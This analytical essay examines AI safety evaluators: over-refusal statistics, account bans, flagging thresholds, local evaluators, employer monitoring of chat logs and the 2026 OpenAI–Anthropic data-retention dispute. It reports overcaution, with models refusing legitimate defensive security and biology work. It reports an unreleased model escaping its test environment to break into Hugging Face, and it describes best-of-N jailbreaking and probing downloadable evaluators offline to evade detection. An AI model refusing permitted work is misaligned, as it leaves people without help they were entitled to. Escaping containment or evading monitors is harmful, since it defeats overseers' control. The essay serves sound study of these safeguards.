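The mildest form of over-restriction is a refusal. If a chatbot refuses to tell the teacher which cleaning products are dangerous together, she can rephrase the question or look it up. The delay may matter much more to someone defending a computer network during an attack.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused or gave only vague help on 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker can use them), 34.3% for analysing malicious software and zero for reading logs.

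The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students explained that they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of prompts without such an explanation. To check whether the first group contained more alarming requests, the researchers removed the explanations and kept the tasks the same. Refusals fell to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to be authorised too, and the models had apparently learned to treat the claim as a warning sign. The study used models from 2024 and measured their own refusals rather than the decisions of separate evaluators, so its percentages are weak evidence about current evaluators. Evaluators still have to distinguish attackers from defenders who use the same words.

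Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, describes how an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to use its usual cloud model to help investigate, the model refused. The company had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with fewer restrictions, and this delayed its response. Talos calls such delays a "safety penalty" and points out that attackers can avoid it by choosing a model that won't refuse. It advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse them, but gives no such measurement itself. Hugging Face could switch quickly only because running open models is its business.

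Biologists face similar refusals, sometimes even when working on safety. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which models were asked to screen 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless items. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of the harmless items and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

A service can also switch the user to a weaker model instead of refusing, as Fable 5 does. At launch, Fable 5's evaluators blocked almost all questions about biology. The Executive Brief reports that Mike Famulare, who models diseases for the Gates Foundation, was among those who said they had been switched. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

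Switching a user to a weaker model without their noticing may be worse than refusing, since a scientist could rely on the weaker model's answer without knowing it. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic said it would tell users when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns. A wrongly flagged user may also have to pay, because Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before Claude starts responding, including those blocked by its biology evaluator. It does this to deter coordinated attacks, and only in the categories with the lowest false positive rates.

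In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology evaluator with more detailed exceptions, which reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Most of the original switches were therefore for requests that Anthropic was later willing to let through, so users' complaints about biology had been largely justified.

A ban is more serious for the user. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. In the previous six months, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, according to an earlier report (Anthropic, 2026). The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%.

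These figures can't show the error rate of evaluators, because Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons, such as use from an unsupported country, and only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. Some of those who didn't appeal were surely spammers who opened another account, while others may have been innocent people who gave up. Still, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months, so many people lost access to a tool they may have needed for work.

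Wrongful suspensions can also affect several accounts at once. OpenAI incorrectly suspended some accounts because of an unspecified "issue" and restored them within three hours. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) dates the incident to 5 June 2026.

### Where to set the threshold

To weigh missed harm against false flags, Hu compares evaluators by a cost per conversation, which in the symbols used above is

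cost = (1 − π)*a* + πλ(1 − *c*).

λ is how many times worse it is to miss a harmful conversation than to flag a harmless one. If the two mistakes were equally bad (λ = 1), the best evaluator for a one-in-a-million threat would flag nothing. How much an evaluator should flag therefore depends on λ, which no test can measure because it is a judgement about how each mistake affects people.

In the example of a billion conversations, a lower threshold might catch 99% of the threats instead of 95%, but flag 1% of harmless conversations instead of 0.1%. The company would then catch 40 more threats and flag about nine million more harmless conversations, or about 225,000 for each extra threat caught.

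If each flag only causes a refusal that wastes five minutes, 225,000 flags waste about nine years of one person's working time. Stopping someone from building a biological weapon justifies that loss, even if only one in a hundred such people would have succeeded. This is the strongest argument for very sensitive evaluators, and Anthropic relies on it. The company judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help with biological weapons that they could not find elsewhere.

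Anthropic built in a "safety margin", a range of requests that it blocks even though they are very probably harmless. It made the cybersecurity margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In biology, the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months until the evaluators improved, which would have hurt everyone else more than it helped biologists.

Blocking harmless requests also means losing their benefits, however. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from the toxic parts of a snake's venom. A refusal that wastes five minutes of a teacher's time might do much more damage to a drug researcher's work, and Fable 5 still switches models for professional work in virology and toxicology. The argument for tolerating such blocks is also weak where a miss would do little harm, or where the same information is in any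 library.

If evaluators referred users to the police, hardly anyone would accept 225,000 visits to harmless people to find one more threat, since a visit can frighten a family, leave a record and occasionally end in violence. Even sending the police to one harmless person for every real threat would require a false positive rate of about one in a million, roughly 500 times lower than the 0.05% that Anthropic measured.

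A company can handle this by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. It might refuse a request at a low score, ask a person to review it at a higher one, and report the user only if there is evidence besides the score. Reports of child sexual abuse material already work partly this way. Of the 15,079 reports Anthropic made in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matches with known illegal files and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. Threats of violence can't be matched to known files in this way, so the reviewer has to look for other evidence, such as a named target, a date or a weapon.

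## Whom does running the system on one's own hardware protect?

An organisation can keep its users' conversations from the AI company by running the AI system on hardware that the organisation controls. Because the company has no copy, it can't read the conversations, report users to the police over them, leak them, lose them to hackers, sell them in a bankruptcy or hand them over under a warrant. It also doesn't learn who uses the system or how often.

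The organisation, however, has a copy. Suppose the chemistry teacher's school stops using the lesson-planning app and runs a model on a server in its basement instead. Her question about poisonous gases no longer goes to an AI company, but the head teacher might see it.

### Who can read what

How much each party can read depends on where the model and the evaluator run.

| Where they run | What the AI company can read | What the organisation can read |
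|---|---|---|
| Model and evaluator on the organisation's servers | Nothing | Everything |
| Evaluator on the organisation's servers, model at the AI company | Everything sent to the model | Everything |
| Model and evaluator on the individual's own device | Nothing | Nothing |

A local evaluator does fairly little for privacy if the model runs on an AI company's servers, because the model needs readable text. The evaluator can still block a message that contains a patient's name before it is sent, and its scores stay with the organisation. But the AI company may run its own evaluator on the messages it receives. It may also keep the text, unless the customer has a zero-data-retention agreement or holds the logs itself, as in a system that OpenAI previewed in August 2026.

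Running the system on an individual's own device keeps the text from both the AI company and the organisation, provided that nobody else manages the device and no software on it sends data elsewhere.

### An evaluator that fits on one computer

Mental health is an obvious use for a local evaluator, since few people would want a stranger to read what they tell a chatbot about self-harm. *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) describes an evaluator for chatbots that offer emotional support, companionship or coaching. It scores each chatbot reply from 0 to 5 on six measures, such as how safely the chatbot handled a crisis and whether it encouraged the user to depend on it. It also flags whether the user is in crisis.

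The evaluator has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion of them for each token. It comes as a file of about 27 gigabytes and runs on a Mac with 48 gigabytes of memory. A Linux computer with a 16-gigabyte graphics card can also run it by keeping part of the model in ordinary memory.

Clinics often remove names from records before sending them to an outside service. Keeman and Keeman argue that running the evaluator locally is safer. Software that removes names can miss some, and the details it leaves may still identify the patient. A transcript that never leaves the machine does not need redacting.

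This is right about the evaluator, but if the chatbot whose conversations it reads runs on an AI company's servers, that company has already received the transcripts. A clinic that wanted the full benefit would have to run the chatbot locally too. Running both locally still wouldn't protect the transcripts if someone stole a laptop or a curious colleague opened the files. Removing names helps a little in both cases, so a clinic could sensibly do that as well.

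With a local evaluator, a clinic also doesn't have to rely on an AI company's model to grade the same company's chatbot. Keeman and Keeman had three commercial models score 3,000 chatbot messages from invented conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored replies from its own family almost a point higher than the other two models did. It flagged chatbot failures in 9.7% of crisis messages, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged them in 30.8%. In one conversation, where the user was in immediate danger of self-harm, Gemini gave full marks for crisis handling to a reply that was warm but didn't direct them to urgent help.

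A psychologist scored 201 of the messages, and the team used these scores to decide how much weight to give each commercial model on each measure. It then trained an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, to reproduce the weighted scores. For the crisis flag, agreement with those scores (κ) rose from 0.65 to 0.82, and the trained model caught 92% of crises. It caught only 49% of unsafe replies, up from 22% before training. Most of the replies it missed encouraged dependence or blurred boundaries, and relatively few mishandled a crisis.

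These results are promising but weak evidence. They measure agreement with the team's own weighted scores. The only psychologist worked for the lab and had helped design the test. The team kept 173 of the psychologist's messages out of training but calculated the results on all 3,000, so the evaluator had apparently seen most of the test messages during training.

The evaluator also raises false flags. It flagged 14% of the messages as crises, while the figure based on the weighted scores was 12%. Since it missed some real crises, it must have wrongly flagged about 3% of the other messages. If only one message in 1,000 came from a person in crisis, about 3 in 100 flags would be right. Somebody at the clinic would have to read the rest, so patients' conversations would still have human readers, who might know the patients.

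### Smaller judges on a laptop

*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) describes an even smaller system, GovLLM. This free software checks whether a model's answers comply with rules on subjects such as privacy, transparency and human oversight. Its judges are four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and all of them ran on a gaming laptop.

Dussert asked the judges four yes-or-no questions about each of 49 example answers. The best judge gave the expected answer 69.1% of the time and the worst 51.5%, while random guessing would give 50%. Asking the questions in one different order cut the best judge's agreement with the expected answers on privacy from 77.5% to 52.5%, though with ten privacy cases some of that drop may be chance.

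A panel that gave each subject to the judge that handled it best reached 72.6%, which is 3.5 percentage points better than the best single judge. (OECD's *GovLLM*, a catalogue entry, gives the gain as 10.9 points, but that is the gain over the average judge.) Dussert chose the judge for each subject using the same 49 cases, so the panel would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

An organisation can therefore run evaluators on very modest hardware, but it shouldn't yet let ones this small decide anything important by themselves.

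### Why companies want their own models

Many companies now want more control over their data, mainly to protect trade secrets. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all chats with its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, for 30 days. An anonymous adviser to companies says many of them had an "almost allergic reaction" to the change (Forlini, 2026, *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*). Some executives fear that AI companies will learn enough from their customers to compete with them. OpenAI and Anthropic say they do not train models on business customers' data.

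A promise not to train on customers' text doesn't cover metadata, which OpenAI and Anthropic both collect from business customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. OpenAI says it uses the metadata to understand how people use its services, and Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises what it collects. Some customers have responded by limiting which models their staff may use and for which tasks.

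Other companies are turning to what the industry calls "sovereign AI", which can mean owning the chips, building a private cloud or running open-weight models. Forlini bases this on interviews and doesn't count how many companies have switched. Some of the warnings also come from interested parties. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, for example, says that companies give up their knowledge as well as their money when they use AI, but Microsoft sells AI services itself.

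Open-weight models take more expertise to run and may lag behind the leading closed models in areas such as coding and financial analysis. A mini PC can run small models but not the most advanced ones. Rob Gregory, security chief at the consultancy Optiv, told Forlini that companies are "trading control for responsibility".

Keeman and Keeman's experience shows what the responsibility involves. Before training their own evaluator, they tried seven open-weight models as judges and found six unusable, because three often failed to give scores in the required format and three gave almost every reply a 4 or 5. The first version of their trained evaluator left the crisis flag out of its output for nearly every message. After the team later compressed the model, it stopped partway through about 16% of its answers. The team found and fixed both faults, but a clinic without engineers might have kept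 using an evaluator that failed to flag crises.

### What an employer can read

A company that runs its AI system in-house to protect its trade secrets also holds whatever its staff type into it. GovLLM, for instance, gives its operator a "complete, queryable record" of what the model wrote, along with the scores. The record is meant for checking the model, but it also contains people's conversations.

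Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) show in *When Less Is More* how much such records can reveal. They studied a medical-device company in China that built its own AI assistant on DeepSeek's models. The platform logs the full text and time of every query. The company required about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month and fined those who repeatedly fell short about 2% of their monthly pay.

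The researchers linked the logs to personnel records and, for more than 500 sales staff, to sales figures. They then used a language model to classify each query as work-related or not, taking into account the employee's position and department. Its classifications agreed well with human ones (κ = 0.815). Under the 200-query rule, 31% of queries were repeated, personal or otherwise off-task. When branches lowered the target to 100, that share fell to 18%.

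Only the researchers sorted the queries. Headquarters lowered the target after complaints from the branches, without reviewing what anyone had typed. But the company had everything it needed to sort them too. Sorting the study's roughly four million queries would cost about $600 at the 2026 price of the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model. Employees couldn't protect themselves by avoiding the assistant, because the company fined people who didn't use it enough. Some employees presumably met the target by asking about their own lives.

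Employers don't need their own hardware to monitor how staff use AI. Microsoft sells Purview Communication Compliance, which searches what staff type into Copilot and other AI systems. An employer chooses which staff to cover and can use keywords or classifiers based on language models. It can also set the tool to review every prompt and answer. The tool can detect the use of outside AI apps from browser and network activity. One of Microsoft's ready-made policies looks for "unethical behavior in AI apps", a phrase that could cover many kinds of behavior.

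Deleting a chat may not keep it from the employer. Under an employer's retention policy, Microsoft stores copies of prompts and answers in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. If the policy keeps messages for 30 days and the employee deletes one after ten days, it stays searchable for at least another 20. Employers can extend these policies to ChatGPT, Google Gemini and DeepSeek. If the employee leaves, the copies remain for as long as the policy requires.

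OpenAI gives business and university customers similar access. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu can export logs of conversations, including chats that a user has locked with a PIN. The logs are available for 30 days, but organisations can download them and keep them indefinitely.

Employers have legitimate reasons to monitor how staff use chatbots. Staff may paste confidential data into a chatbot or use it to harass a colleague, and financial firms have to show regulators that they supervise communications. Microsoft's tool replaces usernames with pseudonyms by default, restricts who can investigate and keeps audit logs. These safeguards should deter a nosy colleague, but they protect less against the employer, which chooses the investigators. A company that builds its own system has no such safeguards unless it adds them.

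There is little evidence so far that employers use chatbot records against staff. Illingworth (2026), in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, writes that nobody has yet shown that an employer disciplined someone for what they typed into a workplace AI tool. However, an employee who misses a promotion because of a chat may never find out why.

Other kinds of workplace monitoring give some reason for concern. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that thousands of employers track workers' location, productivity or communications. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a non-profit that helps workers organise, says employers can now build "dossiers" to punish workers or predict what they will do. She adds that the least powerful workers tend to face the most intrusive methods first. University researchers found that some common monitoring programs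 had passed workers' names and email addresses to hundreds of outside companies. Personal data can therefore leak through an employer's monitoring software even if no AI company receives it.

On-premises deployment protects the organisation from the AI company, but it protects the organisation's clients and staff only from outsiders. To protect staff from their employer too, the organisation could keep no logs, or show an evaluator's warnings only to the person typing. Owning the hardware makes either measure easier, but hardly any employer has to take one, except where workplace law requires it.

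### Scanning on the user's own device

A person who runs a small model on her own laptop avoids monitoring by both the AI company and her employer. She may still want an evaluator, such as one that detects signs of a crisis and shows her a helpline number. That evaluator would moderate the conversation without informing anyone else. If the same evaluator sent an alert to a company or the police, it would be a surveillance tool, even though the full conversation never left her laptop.

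People have already had this argument about encrypted messaging. End-to-end encryption prevents the company that carries a message from reading it, so some governments have considered scanning messages on the sender's phone before they are encrypted. Supporters say this leaves the encryption untouched. The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024) calls that claim misleading because users still lose confidentiality. It examines proposals to search messages for child sexual abuse under a British law, and recommends that the regulator reject them.

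Several of its points apply to evaluators for AI systems. A scanner that users can turn off is unlikely to be much use to the police, so an effective one would have to be compulsory. It would need deep access to the device to stop users from disabling it, and someone would have to update it remotely. Whoever controls the updates can change what it detects. The Internet Society cites an experiment in which researchers built an image scanner that also secretly recognised faces.

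A scanner on the device is also easier to attack. Criminals can reverse-engineer it to learn what it misses. They can also block its alerts or flood the authorities with false ones. An evaluator that anyone can download would be vulnerable in the same way, since an attacker could try thousands of phrasings on their own computer until one escaped detection.

The Internet Society campaigns for strong encryption, and its paper is an argument against scanning rather than a neutral comparison. The paper also deals mostly with images and with messages between people. Someone who uses a remote chatbot would lose less privacy to a scanner on her phone, because the AI company can already read her messages. But someone who runs the model on her own device would lose nearly all the privacy she gained by running it there.

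### What nobody outside can see

Local systems protect privacy, but they also prevent AI companies from detecting dangerous users. OpenAI detected the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account eight months before the attack. It banned the account but did not tell the police. If the shooter had used a model on a home computer, OpenAI would have had no activity to detect. Anthropic says it retains Fable chats only to check for misuse, so a customer who switches to a local model to avoid retention also avoids the check.

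The owner of a local system can also remove the evaluator or retrain it to be more lenient. Training aipsy-judge took less than five hours on one data-centre graphics processor, and weakening an evaluator should be no harder than training it. An organisation could require its staff to leave the evaluator running, but nobody can enforce that rule on a person who owns the computer.

The danger of running a model without outside monitoring depends on who runs it and what it can do. A hospital that moves its note-taking assistant in-house creates little danger, since its staff are identifiable and it can monitor them itself. Forbidding hospitals to run open-weight models wouldn't stop someone planning an attack, who could download one himself. Most of the danger therefore comes from releasing capable models to everyone, rather than from organisations running them locally. Open-weight models are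 less capable than closed ones, which is a drawback for the hospital but also limits what an unmonitored attacker can do. As open-weight models improve, that drawback shrinks and the damage an attacker could do grows.

Unmonitored models also have legitimate uses. Hugging Face used an open-weight model when its usual one refused to help investigate a break-in, and a novelist or a toxicologist might need one for similar reasons.

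An organisation that runs the system on its own hardware loses the provider's view across customers, and it can do less about this than about its other losses. Using Clio, Anthropic found one network of accounts because many of them were making similar requests, although no single conversation broke the rules. If a fraudster sent two such requests to each of 50 companies with their own systems, each company would see only two of the hundred harmless-looking messages. The companies could share what they see, but then information about their users' conversations would again go to outsiders.

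## Can misuse be detected without the AI company keeping conversations?

Even when all of someone's messages go to one AI company, an evaluator that keeps no record of earlier messages can miss misuse spread across several of them. Suppose a homework app is allowed to help pupils but not to write whole essays for them. On Monday a pupil asks for a thesis on the causes of the First World War, on Tuesday for a sample paragraph about alliances, and on Friday for a conclusion. A teacher would answer any one of these requests, but together the answers make up much of an essay.

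Weak evidence from separate requests can add up quickly. Suppose that one pupil in 100 wants a whole essay, and that each such request is three times as likely to come from that pupil as from an honest one. (These numbers are invented.) The odds start at 1 to 99 and triple with each request, so after *n* requests

odds of cheating = 3ⁿ / 99.

One request gives a probability of about 3%, and six together give 88%. If the evaluator keeps no record of earlier requests, the probability stays at about 3%, however many the pupil makes. The formula overstates the gain somewhat because it treats the requests as independent evidence, but an honest pupil writing an essay also asks several questions about it.

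AI companies worry about more serious cases. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from OpenAI, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in another conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions spying and extortion campaigns, and "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. If each variation had a 1% chance of working, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of 300 would work.

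A company could detect many best-of-N attacks without keeping conversations, by counting the blocked requests on each account and deleting the text. But a count would not connect the question about software with the one about remote access, because an evaluator would probably block neither. To connect them, somebody has to keep the text or a fairly detailed summary of it. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about who should keep it.

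### The dispute

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days. These models are Fable, which has extra safeguards and is generally available, and Mythos, which is open only to approved partners. The rule changed nothing for individual subscribers, whose chats Anthropic already kept. Businesses with zero data retention (ZDR) had to give it up when using the new models but could keep it for older ones.

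In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that its retention decision would be unpopular and posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. It still considered retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests.

Instead of following Anthropic, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). PSP is meant to find patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff see the text. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that checking requests one at a time was no longer enough. Its agreement is decent evidence that the problem is real, since OpenAI could have won over Anthropic's unhappy customers more easily by denying it.

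Anthropic announced its own alternative on 1 September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the text in cloud accounts that customers control. Anthropic says it worked with more than 100 customers on the design, and that businesses generally understood the reasons for retention but often found it hard to accept, especially in regulated industries. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to compromise. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

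Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) entered public beta in late November. In *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

The 30-day rule is therefore still the default, but it has exceptions. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, as of early December, the rule covers versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos. Eligible organisations can instead use these models under EFS. The older form of ZDR is available for these models only with Anthropic's express authorisation. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes one such authorisation, a temporary offer of ZDR on Fable for eligible customers' internal business applications. Anthropic can change or withdraw the offer.

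OpenAI's promise has conditions too. After giving a customer written notice, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR for that customer and keep the customer's text in encrypted logs, which staff may not read unless the law requires it. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it can instead keep text that its classifiers flag and have people review it. Reports that contrasted a company that retains data with one that doesn't therefore overstated the difference.

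### Where the text goes

| | 30-day rule | PSP | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or a cloud provider | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| What reads the text | Automated checks, and approved staff in some cases | OpenAI's automated checks | Automated checks run by Anthropic or a cloud provider |
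| Who receives an alert | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI in brief | The customer |
| Who investigates | Anthropic | The customer | The customer |

Suppose a thief steals a bank employee's login and uses it to ask an AI model for help breaking into other companies. Each request might look like ordinary security work on its own. The misuse is easier to spot from the account's history, which shows that the employee used to ask about mortgages.

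Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's automated systems can compare the thief's requests with each other and with the employee's earlier ones. If the systems flag the account, one of a small group of approved reviewers may read the text. Anthropic logs every such access, and the reviewers can't alter or suppress the log. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days, unless the systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. If the bank uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained text stays in that cloud.

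With PSP, the bank stores the text on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's software examines related requests together. If the software detects an attack, the bank receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the alert's category and severity, such as "cyberattack, high". OpenAI can use this to decide whether to act against the account. The bank investigates using its own records. If it thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can appeal and choose which text to share.

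OpenAI also announced a version of PSP for customers who do not want to store the text themselves. OpenAI stores it for them, encrypted with keys that the customers control and OpenAI's staff do not have. ZDR's exception for images that may show child sexual abuse applies to both versions.

With EFS, the text goes to the bank's own cloud account. Automated checks scan a "rolling window" of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen logins. When they find a pattern, they produce what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The case contains no prompts or responses, and the bank's security team can retrieve it from the bank's storage or feed it into its usual security software (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own version of the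 service, the cloud provider runs the checks and the data stays within that provider's systems.

Anthropic says that human reviewers are still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false flags. Many customers wanted their own staff to do this review, because strict rules govern who may see legal advice, unpublished financial information or drug safety reports. One drawback is that a bank's security team, for example, sees far fewer attacks on AI systems than Anthropic does, although it knows the bank well.

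Customers have to opt in to each of these protections separately: storage in their own account, their own encryption keys, and review without Anthropic's staff. If a customer chose only the keys, Anthropic's reviewers would presumably still read flagged text. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers who store the text pay their cloud provider to store and move it.

Zero data retention (ZDR) also doesn't cover some features, including the EFS version. If a law firm uploads a contract through Anthropic's Files API, Anthropic keeps the file until the firm deletes it or it expires. The firm can't rely on the system to block the upload.

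What happens to flagged text is less clear. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the text has moved to the customer's storage. But a section of Anthropic's documentation on retention "regardless of arrangement" says the company may keep flagged chats for up to two years, even with ZDR. The section doesn't mention EFS by name. A law firm that wants to rely on EFS should have its contract state whether Anthropic can keep flagged chats, because those are the ones most likely to interest a court or a journalist.

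### When a customer ignores an alert

OpenAI and Anthropic do not say in their announcements what happens if a customer receives an alert and does nothing. Customers often have good reason to act. A bank wants to know if someone has stolen an employee's login. It also wants to know if an AI agent has exceeded its instructions and broken into an internal database, which EFS is meant to detect too.

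The customer has less reason to act when other people bear the harm. A software company may not want to investigate a client who pays well and seems to be attacking somebody else. A small firm may have nobody with time to read the alerts. At worst, the customer is the attacker and would learn from an alert which activity the checks had detected.

OpenAI has some protection against this because it receives the category and severity of each alert. It could restrict a customer whose serious alerts continue, but it couldn't read the text first, so it might punish a security company for doing its job. Anthropic says that flags under EFS go "directly to the customer" and doesn't mention receiving a copy. If it doesn't receive one, it may never learn of an attack that the customer ignores.

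This outcome is odd because Anthropic at first insisted on keeping the text. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia as saying in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate cases, while OpenAI wanted customers to hold the case and the AI company to hold the alert. According to Anthropic's account of EFS, the customer now holds both the case and the alert.

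The risk is smaller than it sounds, because only eligible organisations can use EFS and a criminal gang would have trouble passing as a large bank. EFS also leaves the checks on individual requests in place, so an evaluator can still block an openly dangerous request even if nobody reads the alerts. The AI company could reduce the risk further by requiring customers to report whether each serious alert was real, false or unresolved. It could check for missing reports without seeing any conversations.

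### Staff can't read it, but software can

The companies' privacy claims are mostly about whether people read the text. OpenAI promises that its "personnel" will not have access to it, and Anthropic promises that no review by its employees is required. Neither promise covers the company's software, which still needs readable text.

Encryption keys don't remove this problem, because they don't limit what Anthropic's software looks for while it has access to the data. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains that Anthropic uses the customer's key to encrypt certain data in storage. The customer can check when the key was used and can withdraw Anthropic's access. Withdrawal can take up to an hour to take effect, and it makes the protected data permanently inaccessible, even to the customer.

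Denying staff access to the text is still valuable, and customer-controlled storage adds much of the protection of an on-premises system. Police or a litigant who wanted old conversations would have to ask the customer, who knows which are confidential and can object in court.

The remaining danger is that an AI company could widen what its software looks for. If it added "criticism of the government" to the list, an alert with only a category and a severity would be enough to label a user an opponent. OpenAI describes its signal as "narrowly defined", but OpenAI sets that definition and could change it.

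In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that encryption and hardware that proves which code is running can give firmer guarantees than company policy alone. He also lists problems these designs raise, including how to handle appeals and software updates.

For employees, the new systems may even be worse than the old form of ZDR, under which the AI company deleted the text and the employer did not have to keep a copy. With EFS or customer-stored PSP, the employer must keep what its staff type so that the software can check it. Anthropic's documentation says that "not stored" means "not stored by Anthropic". The employer controls the keys and access policies, so it can presumably read the text, and it receives alerts that show it where to look. Little changes for staff at the many large employers that already kept such records, but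 if an employer kept none, the move to "zero retention" creates a record of its staff's conversations.

### Does keeping the text catch more misuse?

Neither company's announcement gives detection rates with and without retention. Anthropic says it has seen "substantial evidence of attempted misuse", from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Pogorelec mentions one operation, described in Anthropic's September threat report, that targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen logins from one session to the next. The case shows that attackers spread their work over many requests, but not how many such attacks a 30-day record catches that checks on single requests would miss.

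A company could fairly easily measure how much detection depends on keeping conversations. It could run its evaluators on confirmed attacks with no memory, then with a day, a week and 30 days of text, and publish the share caught each time. It would need to do the same with harmless accounts, because a longer record gives an evaluator more chances to find a suspicious pattern by accident. In an ordinary week, a security engineer might ask about a software weakness on Monday, remote access on Wednesday and detection tools on Friday. But a longer record might also show that all three questions concern her employer's own network. OpenAI makes this plausible argument for looking at more context, but only a test can show which effect is larger.

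The length of the record also matters. Anthropic does not say in its announcement how long the rolling window in EFS is. In the essay example, a pupil who made one request every 12 days would never have more than three in a 30-day window, so the evaluator's estimate would stop at 21% instead of reaching 88%. An attacker could space out requests in the same way, but the attack would be much slower.

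Anthropic's conduct suggests that retention is less essential for some customers than the August risk report implied. Less than three weeks after that report, it offered eligible businesses ZDR on Fable until EFS was ready, so for months the evaluators checked those businesses' requests one at a time. Anthropic may have given way to its customers or, more charitably, it may know these organisations and expect little misuse from their staff. But one of its reasons for monitoring over time is that employees' logins can be stolen, which can happen at reputable organisations too.

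There is a strong case for keeping some memory, since two rivals agree that single checks miss attacks and the arithmetic supports this. The case for the AI company holding that memory is much weaker, because PSP and EFS are both designed to run the checks on text that the customer stores. It is not yet known whether they work as well as the 30-day rule. If they do, Anthropic's original rule imposed more on its customers than was necessary for safety.

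### Who is left out

These protections are for organisations. According to Axios, OpenAI designed PSP for eligible enterprise and API customers, and its ZDR controls do not cover people with Free, Go, Plus or Pro accounts. Anthropic excludes its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans from ZDR and keeps chats on those plans under its consumer rules.

Both companies explain why businesses need the protection. OpenAI points to financial records, health data and confidential research, and to organisations' duties to the people they serve. Anthropic says that banks and others would have to notify their customers and update contracts if an AI company held their data. Anthropic says only that the June rule did not affect individuals because it already kept their chats, which does not explain why they should have less privacy than businesses. People also tell chatbots about their health and debts, and a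 patient's health information is just as private when she types it herself as when her hospital does.

A better reason is that an organisation can investigate its own users, while an individual can't usefully investigate himself. If a man planning a shooting were the only person alerted about his chats, the alert would protect nobody. Someone else has to judge whether he is dangerous or writing fiction, and that usually means reading what he wrote.

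This justifies human review of a few flagged chats, but not keeping everyone's chats in a form that staff could open. OpenAI's plan to encrypt business customers' stored text with keys that its staff do not have could, in principle, work for individuals. A user whose account was flagged could then choose between sharing the relevant chats and accepting a restriction. For threats to life, the company would need a way to open the text without the user's consent, and it would have to convince users that it opened chats only in those cases. The system would also cost more to run, and some users would lose their chat history because they lost their keys.

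If the maker of the chemistry teacher's lesson-planning app qualified for PSP, OpenAI's staff could no longer read her question about poisonous gases. The app's maker would store it instead. If the software raised an alert, the maker's staff would decide whether to open her chat.

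## Can users verify what an evaluator is looking for?

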